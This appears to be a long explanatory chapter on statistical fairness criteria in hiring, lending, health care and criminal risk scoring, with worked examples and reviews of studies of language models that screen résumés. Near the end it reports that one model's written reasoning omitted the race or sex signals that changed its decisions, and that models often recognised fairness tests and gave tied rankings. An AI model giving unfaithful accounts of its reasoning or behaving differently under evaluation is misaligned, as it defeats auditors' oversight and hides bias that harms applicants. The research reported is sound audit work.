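An employer reading the tool's recommendations does not yet know who is qualified, and wants to know how likely a recommended applicant is to be so. Predictive parity requires this probability to be the same in every group:

P(qualified | selected, group a) = P(qualified | selected, group b)

A recommendation is right 80% of the time for men (400 of 500) and 63% of the time for women (240 of 380), so predictive parity fails. Grazioso and colleagues observe that this kind of criterion reflects the decision-maker's point of view, while equalized odds reflects that of the person being assessed. But their interests overlap, because an employer who noticed the difference might start to discount the tool's recommendations of women, including the 240 who deserved them.

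Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that a group's positive predictions may be less reliable either because the group faces a lower cutoff or because fewer of its members have the outcome. The lower figure for women therefore does not prove that the tool is lenient towards them, and in the example their lower base rate accounts for the whole difference. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot in general satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, as a later section proves. Predictive parity also does not measure the reliability of rejections. In the example, rejections are more reliable for women, because 10% of the rejected women were qualified, compared with 20% of the rejected men.

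Predictive parity lumps together everyone above a cutoff. Calibration applies to each score separately:

P(qualified | score = s, group a) = P(qualified | score = s, group b), for every score s

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) notes that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular cutoff. Suppose the employer buys a new tool that gives each applicant one of three scores for their chance of being qualified.

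| Score | Men | Of whom qualified | Women | Of whom qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 300 | 180 |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 600 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 300 |

The tool is calibrated, because each score means the same for men as for women. If the employer recommends everyone with a score of at least 60%, 480 of the 600 recommended men are qualified (80%), but only 270 of the 400 recommended women are (68%). The rates differ because most of the recommended men have the top score and most of the recommended women have the middle one. Predictive parity would hold if the employer raised the cutoff to 90%, so a certificate of predictive parity means little unless it states the cutoff.

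Leaving sex out of a model can make its scores less well calibrated. A later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives an example from Broward County, Florida, where a tool called COMPAS scored defendants' risk of reoffending without considering sex. Among defendants with a score of seven, about 55% of women and 65% of men reoffended. A judge who detained everyone with that score would have held women to a stricter standard. Wisconsin avoids this by using separate risk tools for women and men, but an employer that did the same would risk a claim of direct discrimination.

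A lender can also easily discriminate while using calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants, who tend to live in areas with high default rates. The bank scores people by postcode alone and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns away creditworthy Black applicants because of where they live. This resembles redlining, an illegal practice with a long history in American banking.

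### The argument for equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds partly because it puts the cost of poor predictions on the organisation that makes them. A lender may predict repayment less accurately for a small minority than for the majority. If the lender only maximises profit, it may not find it worthwhile to improve these predictions, and reliable borrowers in the minority go without loans. Equalized odds prohibits the lender from being more accurate for the majority than for the minority. The lender therefore loses money until it finds better information about the people whose repayment it predicts badly, which only the lender can do.

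They tested the idea on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming a lender that makes money on borrowers whose risk of default is below 18%. With one cutoff for everyone, the lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than others. Equal opportunity yielded 92.8% of the maximum, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds cost more than equal opportunity because the lender could no longer benefit from its more accurate predictions about white borrowers.

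Hardt and colleagues illustrate the limits of such a test by comparing two lenders. One adjusts a sound financial score according to the applicant's race, or a stand-in for race such as the languages spoken at home. The other looks only at wealth, which affects repayment directly but differs between races. Most people would judge these lenders differently, but in the case the paper constructs, the scores, outcomes and racial groups have identical statistics for both, so no audit of those three things could tell the lenders apart. Hardt and colleagues recommend using equalized odds to find problems that need investigation and caution against treating a pass as proof of fairness.

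### Inframarginality

The main objection to equalized odds is that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the model treats the group. For example, the three-score tool gives accurate scores, and the employer applies the same 60% cutoff to everyone. But the tool recommends 96% of the qualified men (480 of 500) and 90% of the qualified women (270 of 300), and its false positive rates are 24% for men and 19% for women. It therefore fails equalized odds, even though the employer treats men and women with the same score alike.

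Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. To find out whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard, one would look at the people at the margin, who only just pass or only just fail. Error rates also count people far from the margin, and groups differ in how many such people they contain.

The employer could equalise the true positive rates by rejecting 50 of the 200 men who scored 60%. About 30 of the rejected men would be qualified, and the employer would still recommend every woman with the same score. Alternatively, it could raise the women's rate to 96% by recommending about 360 of the women who scored 5%, of whom only 18 would be qualified.

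Medical data show the same effect. The later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* estimates diabetes risk from a survey of about 15,000 American adults. If doctors screened everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they would screen 79% of the Asian Americans who did not have diabetes and 67% of the white Americans who did not. The gap arises because diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%, compared with 9%). Closing the gap would mean not screening some higher-risk Asian Americans or screening some lower-risk white Americans.

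Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the claim that equal error rates encourage better predictions. They built a model of violent reoffending from the Broward County data. It ranked a random reoffender as riskier than a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, although the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then discarded information about Black defendants until the false positive rates matched, by which point the 76% had fallen to 57%, barely above the 50% expected from chance.

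Like the selection rate, the false positive rate depends on who applies. If another 200 unqualified women applied and the original hiring tool rejected them all, the women's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 16%.

The objection shows that a gap in error rates is not enough to prove discrimination. It is weaker when the scores are in doubt. The bank that scored people by postcode also applied a single cutoff to everyone, and its low true positive rate for Black applicants would have been a useful clue. An auditor who finds such a gap should examine the model's inputs and labels before attributing it to differences in risk between the groups.

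### When the label is biased

All these criteria except demographic parity rely on the recorded outcome. Suppose, as before, that the employer's records wrongly mark 100 capable women as unqualified, and that the tool recommended 20 of them, the same share as among other women marked unqualified. In an audit based on these records, the true positive rate is 80% for both sexes. But 400 women were actually qualified, and the tool recommended 260 of them, or 65%. The tool would therefore pass the audit for equalized odds even though it doesn't meet that criterion.

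The best-known real case is a commercial program widely used in American health care to pick out patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra help if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

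Medical records showed that Black patients with scores at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while white patients with the same scores had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients before the hospital offered them the same help.

The cause was the training label, the cost of a patient's care, which the developer had treated as a measure of need. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Across the sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients, while their care cost only 12% more. An auditor who checked the scores against cost would have found little wrong, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validation would have cleared the model.

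The researchers estimated the effect by simulating a fairer selection. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a digest from an American health care foundation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until patients on either side of the cutoff were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those receiving extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

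These figures describe one hospital more than a decade ago, and researchers have since used the data to develop better methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool called AEquity, which compares possible labels before a developer chooses one. In the health-cost case it needed only 1,024 records, about 3% of those available. The wider problem of fair health spending remains unsolved. In 2025 Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* proposed fairer formulas for Medicare Advantage, an American insurance programme that spends more than $450 billion a year.

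More data will not necessarily correct for a biased label, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) explain in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. A model that uses the neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more arrests for this person, but it may wrongly suggest more crime. Adding the neighbourhood can therefore improve the model's results in an audit against arrest records while making it worse at predicting crime, which is its real task.

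An auditor can reduce the problem by testing a model against more than one outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness. Some outcomes are also more trustworthy than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that developers of criminal risk tools often predict arrests for violent crime, because arrests for minor offences such as drug use depend more on whom the police choose to stop.

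### When nobody knows the outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the algorithm because the hospital kept medical records on all its patients, whether or not they received extra help. Employers have no such records on the applicants they reject, and a bank only learns whether someone repays if it lends to them.

Suppose the employer interviews everyone the original hiring tool recommended and learns which of them are qualified. It can then test predictive parity, but it doesn't know how many of the 500 men and 620 women the tool rejected were qualified. The women's true positive rate could be anywhere from 28% (240 of 860), if all the rejected women were qualified, to 100%, if none were. The range for men is 44% to 100%. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether equal opportunity holds, and the false positive rates are just as uncertain.

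The later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* defines error rates by what would have happened if the organisation had selected the person. A college would satisfy this form of equalized odds if, among applicants who would graduate if admitted, it admitted the same share of each racial group, and if it did the same among applicants who would not graduate. An auditor using this definition knows what to measure but still lacks data on whether rejected applicants would have graduated.

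Many auditors fall back on selection rates. Grazioso and colleagues consider demographic parity suitable where outcomes are unavailable or untrustworthy.

In lending, an auditor can sometimes use repayment records from other lenders. Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. A credit bureau can observe this for people whom a particular bank turned down if they have credit with another lender, but people whom every lender refuses do not appear in the data. The bank also cares more about default on its own loan, which is less common. At the score where 18% of people defaulted on some account, only about 2% would have defaulted on a given new loan.

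Lenders also use reject inference, in which they take the records of accepted applicants and estimate from them how similar applicants they rejected would have behaved. The estimate is inaccurate if the rejected applicants differ in ways the records do not capture, and an auditor cannot easily check whether they do.

The most reliable approach is to randomly select a few of the people the tool would have rejected. If the employer interviewed 100 of the 620 rejected women and found 10 of them qualified, it could estimate that about 62 of the 620 were. The women's true positive rate would then be about 79%, close to the real figure of 80%, but with such a small sample the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points. Extra interviews cost an employer little, but a bank that lends to randomly chosen rejected applicants will lose money on some of the loans, and the borrowers who default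 will suffer too.

An agency looking for fraud can collect this evidence more easily, because it can investigate a random sample of people regardless of their scores. DUO's records mostly concern students with high scores, so they are a poor substitute for such a sample.

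## Equal treatment of comparable individuals

A woman rejected for an interview usually wants to know whether a man with the same application would have got one. Selection rates and error rates cannot show this because they describe groups. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another. These biases may cancel out, leaving equal selection rates.

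Researchers have proposed several definitions of fair treatment for individuals. One requires developers to withhold the protected trait from the model, another requires the model to treat similar people similarly, and a third requires that each decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. A tool can satisfy one of these definitions and violate another.

### Withholding the protected trait

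The simplest approach, called fairness through unawareness, is to delete sex and ethnicity from the data. A certifier can check this by reading the list of inputs. But proxies such as postcodes remain, so the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes this standard as too permissive.

Even weak proxies can reveal a person's sex when a model combines them. Suppose the employer deletes names and sex from its 2,000 applications, half of which come from women. Three features remain, each three times as common among the women as among the men: a career break, a part-time job and the word "volunteered". The last feature is realistic. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) cites research showing that women's résumés more often contain words like "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contain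 "repaired" and "competed".

Someone who knows only that an applicant has one of these features can be 75% sure that the applicant is a woman. If the features occur independently within each sex, the odds that an applicant with all three is a woman are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. A model trained on the decisions of managers who turned women down can use this combination much as it would have used the deleted column.

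Anonymising free text is harder still. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine language models in which the prose of anonymised résumés still revealed applicants' demographic identity. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks added a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. The models they tested favoured applicants linked to historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College over those linked to mostly white Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of similar standing in the same cities, though the colleges may differ in other ways.

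### Treating similar people similarly

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues took the opposite approach in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They start from a measure of how different two people are for the purpose of a particular task. This distance, d, runs from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. For a yes-or-no decision about applicants x and y, the condition is

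|P(selected | x) − P(selected | y)| ≤ d(x, y)

The difference between two people's chances must not exceed the distance between them. If a man has a 70% chance of an interview and the distance between him and a woman is 0.1, her chance must be between 60% and 80%. If the distance is 0, their chances must be equal.

This condition is hard for a tool with a fixed cutoff to meet. An applicant just above the cutoff has a selection probability of 1 and one just below has a probability of 0, although the two are almost identical. A developer could satisfy the condition by randomizing decisions near the cutoff, or could apply it to the scores instead of the decisions.

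The result depends on how people define the distance between individuals. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who differ in their attributes but may have a similar risk of stroke. In hiring, someone must decide whether a two-year career break makes a woman less similar to a man who never took one. If it does, the tool may give her a lower chance, so the earlier dispute about legitimate factors arises here too.

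The distance between individuals also limits the gap in selection rates between groups. Suppose the assessor of the invented hiring tool treats equally qualified applicants as alike and sets the distance between a qualified and an unqualified applicant at 1. The assessor can then pair 300 qualified women with qualified men, 500 unqualified women with unqualified men, and the remaining 200 unqualified women with qualified men. The average distance over all 1,000 pairs is 0.2, so if the tool meets the condition, its selection rate for men can exceed its rate for women by at most 20 percentage points. If equal shares of men and women were qualified, the average distance would be 0 and the condition would guarantee demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues give general conditions under which fairness to individuals produces equal selection rates, and propose ways to force equal rates when it does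 not.

### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. As *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) explains, it requires the same prediction for the actual person and for a counterfactual version of that person who belongs to another group. For a woman with application data x,

P(selected, with sex set to woman | x, woman) = P(selected, with sex set to man | x, woman)

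Both sides concern the same woman. To calculate the right-hand side, the assessor needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about which facts influence which others. The assessor uses the woman's data to estimate the background facts about her that do not depend on her sex, then changes her sex in the model, recalculates everything that sex influences, and runs the tool on the result.

Suppose a tool recommends everyone with at least five unbroken years of work experience, and a woman applies with four. According to the causal model, women's longest unbroken period of work is two years shorter than if they had been men. As a man, she would therefore have had six years, and the tool would have recommended her. This makes the tool counterfactually unfair to her, even though it does not know her sex and would also reject a man with four years. An assessor who measured similarity by unbroken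 experience would see nothing wrong with her treatment.

The verdict depends on the assumed two-year difference. If the difference were only six months, the counterfactual man would have four and a half years, the tool would reject him too, and the woman would have no complaint under this definition. A certifier cannot determine the difference by examining the tool, because it depends on how careers develop.

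### The paired test

A certifier can use a paired test to check whether a decision changes when only the signs of an applicant's sex or ethnicity change. Economists have long tested employers in this way. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, trace the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan, who reported in 2004 that fictitious résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than those with Black-sounding names.

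To test a screening tool for sex discrimination, the certifier proceeds as follows:

1. Collect realistic applications for the jobs the tool will handle.
2. Choose many names that people reliably associate with men or with women, and that are alike in other respects, such as how common they are.
3. Make two copies of each application that differ only in the name and any other chosen signal, such as a pronoun.
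4. Submit the copies separately, with the settings the employer will use.
5. Count the pairs in which the tool recommended both copies, neither, only the man's or only the woman's.

Suppose a certifier does this with 1,000 applications.

| | Woman's copy recommended | Woman's copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's copy recommended | 400 | 45 |
| Man's copy rejected | 25 | 530 |

The tool recommended 44.5% of the men's copies and 42.5% of the women's, a gap of two percentage points. Only the 70 pairs with different decisions contribute to the gap. If the name made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour the man or the woman. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for chance:

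χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the man succeeded, and c is the number in which only the woman did. The result is 19² ÷ 70, or 5.2. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, so the certifier has reasonable evidence that names affect the decisions.

The women's impact ratio of 0.96 is well above the four-fifths threshold, but that threshold is a guide to indirect discrimination. A paired test is used to detect direct discrimination, where even a small gap matters because the applications are otherwise identical.

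The certifier should report b and c as well as the gap. If the tool had favoured only the man in 200 pairs and only the woman in another 200, the gap would be zero and the tool would pass McNemar's test, even though 400 applicants would have received a different decision under another name. Submitting some applications twice with the same name would show how many of these differences come from randomness in the tool.

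### The benchmark from human-run hiring

For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large US companies. They aimed to send four pairs of applications to each of 125 jobs per company, with every job in a different county. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The companies contacted about 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9%.

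Discrimination was concentrated in certain companies. The fifth that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants and expected at most about one of these to be wrongly identified.

Men and women had the same chance of contact on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. If each employer sets up a screening tool differently, a certifier who looks only at the overall average could miss this kind of discrimination.

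### Language models that screen résumés

Employers can use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge from a résumé whether to interview an applicant. Wilson and Caliskan tested a related kind of system, the embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. They added 120 first names to more than 500 résumés, compared the résumés with more than 500 job descriptions, and looked at the 10% most similar to each description.

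White names did significantly better than Black names in 85.1% of the tests on three models, and Black names did significantly better in 8.6%. Male names did significantly better than female names in 51.9%, and female names in 11.1%. White male names did better than Black male names in every test. These percentages show how often a difference was significant, not how large it was.

The result for race also depended on the choice of names. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had used white names that appear more often in ordinary text than the Black names. When they switched to equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models were probably responding in part to how common a name was.

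Karvonen and Marks found gaps in favor of Black applicants, but only in more realistic conditions. They tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 110 real IT résumés, with instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. When the prompt also described Meta and its company culture, these three models recommended Black applicants for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white applicants with the same résumé. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11.

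Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Across all conditions, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. A certifier who relied on the models' written reasoning would have missed the unequal treatment, because the reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed.

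Gao and colleagues tested 14 models with a design similar to that of Kline and colleagues. Each model gave yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants for real job postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. This gap of 2.12 percentage points is almost identical to the gap among human employers, and McNemar's statistic is about 186. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male applicants.

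| Model | White rate minus Black rate (points) | Male rate minus female rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The largest racial gap in the study was 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants, for Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest gender gap was 5.80 points in favour of women, for Claude 3 Haiku. Neither gap was distinguishable from zero for GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026.

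*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for multiple comparisons. Black job applicants received ratings 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

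### Why the results point in different directions

Gao and colleagues suggest that training explains the reversal. A model first learns from a huge body of text that contains its writers' prejudices, and the developer then trains it further to behave acceptably. In their view, this further training first overcorrected for the prejudices and later brought models closer to equal treatment. OpenAI's models fit the pattern, with a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white applicants for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.61 in favour of Black applicants for GPT-4o-mini, and almost none for GPT-5.4-mini. But only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024, and Gao and colleagues did not compare any model before and after the further training.

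The instructions against discrimination might also have made models overcompensate, but this would explain only part of the gaps, because Gao and colleagues gave no such instruction and still found smaller gaps in favour of Black and female applicants. Karvonen and Marks suspected the language about diversity in Meta's description of itself, but removing it left the gap about as large. Nobody yet knows why company details had so much effect. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their reassuring result does not show how the newest models would respond to such details.

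The task also matters. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model's average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. However, the versions differed in wording as well as name, with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones.

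Keita and colleagues then tested a male name, title and pronoun separately from masculine wording on 300 résumés, using four models. The male name, title and pronoun raised the estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three of the models when the prompt described the model as an ordinary recruiter, but raised it in only one model when the prompt described a senior expert with fairness training. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all four models under both descriptions. A test that changed only names would therefore have missed much of the gap.

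The wording of the job advertisement can have a similar effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models and explicitly stated each candidate's sex or race. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and cooperative language partly reversed the effect. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates. In the main comparison of men and women, the job titles changed along with the wording, so the titles may also have contributed to the effect.

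Some effects have no consistent direction. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under different applicant names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the sentence assessing the applicant varied with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. No group consistently gained or lost, so a test that looks only at average gaps could miss these differences, as in the example with 200 changed decisions in each direction.

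### Can sex or race change while everything else stays the same?

The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the idea of switching someone's sex or race while holding everything else fixed. They argue that sex is a social category, made up partly of the roles and expectations that a causal model treats as its effects. If being a woman in a particular labour market partly means facing certain expectations about work and children, changing "woman" to "man" while keeping those expectations does not describe a coherent alternative. The seemingly technical choice of what to hold fixed is then partly a judgement about what is fair.

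One reply is that a paired test changes what the employer believes about an applicant's sex, not the sex itself. Kline and colleagues describe their experiment as manipulating employers' perceptions, and they note that an employer who acts on perceived race or sex has engaged in disparate treatment whatever the motive. This is a good defence of the claim that the name on an application changed a decision.

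Counterfactual fairness still requires an account of how a woman's career would have gone had she been a man. Supporters can reply that an assessor should state the assumptions behind that account and report how the verdict changes with them, as it did when the assumed effect on careers was reduced from two years to six months. Even then, the verdict depends on whether those assumptions are convincing.

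The objection also raises a practical problem for paired tests, because names can convey more than sex and race, such as parents' income and education. Kline and colleagues found no detectable difference in how employers responded to different names within the same group, which suggests that the names mainly conveyed race and sex. A certifier cannot assume the same of a language model, because Wilson and Caliskan's results reversed when they matched names by how common they were.

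### What a passed paired test leaves untested

The two copies in a pair contain the same career, so the test cannot detect discrimination through proxies. The tool that requires five unbroken years of experience would pass because it would reject both copies of an application with a career break and accept both copies of one without, even if many more women than men take breaks. A certifier needs data on real applicants to find such indirect discrimination. Passing also does not show that the tool chooses qualified people, since a lottery would pass too.

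A pass applies only to the prompt, model and type of question in the test. Vohra and Ravikiran found that when models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, an effect at least as large as any effect of race they measured. An employer who adds a company description or asks for a ranking instead of a yes-or-no answer is using the tool in a way the certifier has not tested.

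Models may also recognise when they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four copies of a profile under different names, the models always ranked the copies equally. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it, without prompting, as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks to copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a bias, but a certifier learns nothing from a comparison that always ends in a tie. When the researchers mixed names among profiles of varying quality, the models described the request as a fairness test without prompting only 2% of the time.

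A paired test of the software does not measure how recruiters respond to its recommendations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that had racial preferences. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, so an employer cannot count on human review to correct a bias the test missed.

Finally, a test can miss a gap that is small but affects many people. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, the shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants, with a margin of error from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. If the true gap were 0.5 points, a tool that screened 100,000 Black applicants would shortlist 500 fewer of them than if they had white names.

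## Why the criteria cannot all be met

The original hiring tool satisfies equalized odds, but its recommendations are less reliable for women and its impact ratio is below four-fifths. Even a more skilful developer could not have closed all these gaps at once, because some gap will remain as long as a larger share of the men are qualified and the tool makes mistakes. Researchers who studied school and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026). The issue came up again in 2016 in a dispute about criminal defendants in Florida.

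### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores through a public records request and checked which defendants were charged with a new crime within two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

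| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Rated higher risk and reoffended | 1,369 (63% of those rated higher risk) | 505 (59%) |
| Rated higher risk but did not reoffend | 805 (45% of those who did not reoffend) | 349 (23%) |
| Rated low risk but reoffended | 532 (28% of those who reoffended) | 461 (48%) |

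A "positive" here is a higher-risk rating, so a false positive can deprive someone of their freedom. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk rating, and ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against them. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. ProPublica's own counts support this, since a higher-risk rating was correct for 63% of the Black defendants who received one and 59% of the white defendants.

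Both calculations were right. They use the same false positives, 805 and 349, but ProPublica divided them by the number of people who did not reoffend, while Northpointe's measure divides them by the number of people rated higher risk.

Chouldechova shows that if courts added a fixed penalty for a higher-risk rating, the average difference in punishment between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend would equal that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the penalty were twelve months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones. Differences in age, sex, criminal record and current charge explained only part of the gap in false positive rates.

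ProPublica's data contained an error, which Barenstein describes in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). For defendants scored less than two years before the data ended, ProPublica kept those who had reoffended and dropped the rest. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%, so the table probably overstates both the base rates and how often a higher-risk rating was right. ProPublica's main finding still holds, because the error hardly affects the false negative rates and does not affect the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend.

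### Error rates and reliability

The conflict follows from counting people. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The tool selects N × p × TPR qualified people and N × (1 − p) × FPR unqualified people. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of selected people who are qualified. For every qualified person selected, there are then (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV unqualified ones, which means

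(1 − p) × FPR ÷ (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, their false positive rates can differ only through the first factor, p ÷ (1 − p), the odds that a member of the group is qualified. So if the groups' base rates differ, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool selects no unqualified people.

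For the men in the hiring example, the formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. Suppose the developer wants 80% of the women recommended to be qualified, as with the men, while the tool still finds 80% of the qualified women. The women's odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43, so their false positive rate must fall to 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.086. The tool would then recommend 60 unqualified women instead of 140. It would recommend 300 women in total, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.76 to 0.60, which is also the ratio of the base rates, 30% to 50%. The two ratios always match when both groups have the same TPR and the same PPV, because a group's selection rate is p × TPR ÷ PPV.

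For COMPAS, the odds of reoffending were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and true positive rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. It was 1.9 times as high, so the difference in base rates accounts for much of the gap but not all. COMPAS also flagged 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended, compared with 52% of the white defendants who did, which further raised the false positive rate for Black defendants.

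A developer can choose which equality to give up. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS had kept its ratings equally reliable and lowered its false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, it would have missed about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. She thinks giving up equal reliability might be better in some cases. If COMPAS's error rates for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, a higher-risk rating would have been right about 70% of the time for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

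Some combinations are impossible. If the hiring tool kept recommending 140 unqualified women, it would also have to recommend 560 qualified women to reach 80% reliability, but only 300 qualified women applied.

### Error rates and selection rates

The selection rate combines the two groups of people the tool selects:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

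gap in selection rates = (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

For the hiring tool this is (0.50 − 0.30) × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.12, the gap of 12 percentage points found in the earlier audit. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) derives the same relation. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the tool selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones and is no better than selecting at random.

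The table shows the women's results if the tool always finds 80% of the qualified women and the developer adds one other requirement. The men's results do not change.

| | Recommended | FPR | PPV | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 20% | 80% | – |
| Women, equal false positive rates | 380 | 20% | 63% | 0.76 |
| Women, equally reliable recommendations | 300 | 9% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Women, equal selection rates | 500 | 37% | 48% | 1.00 |

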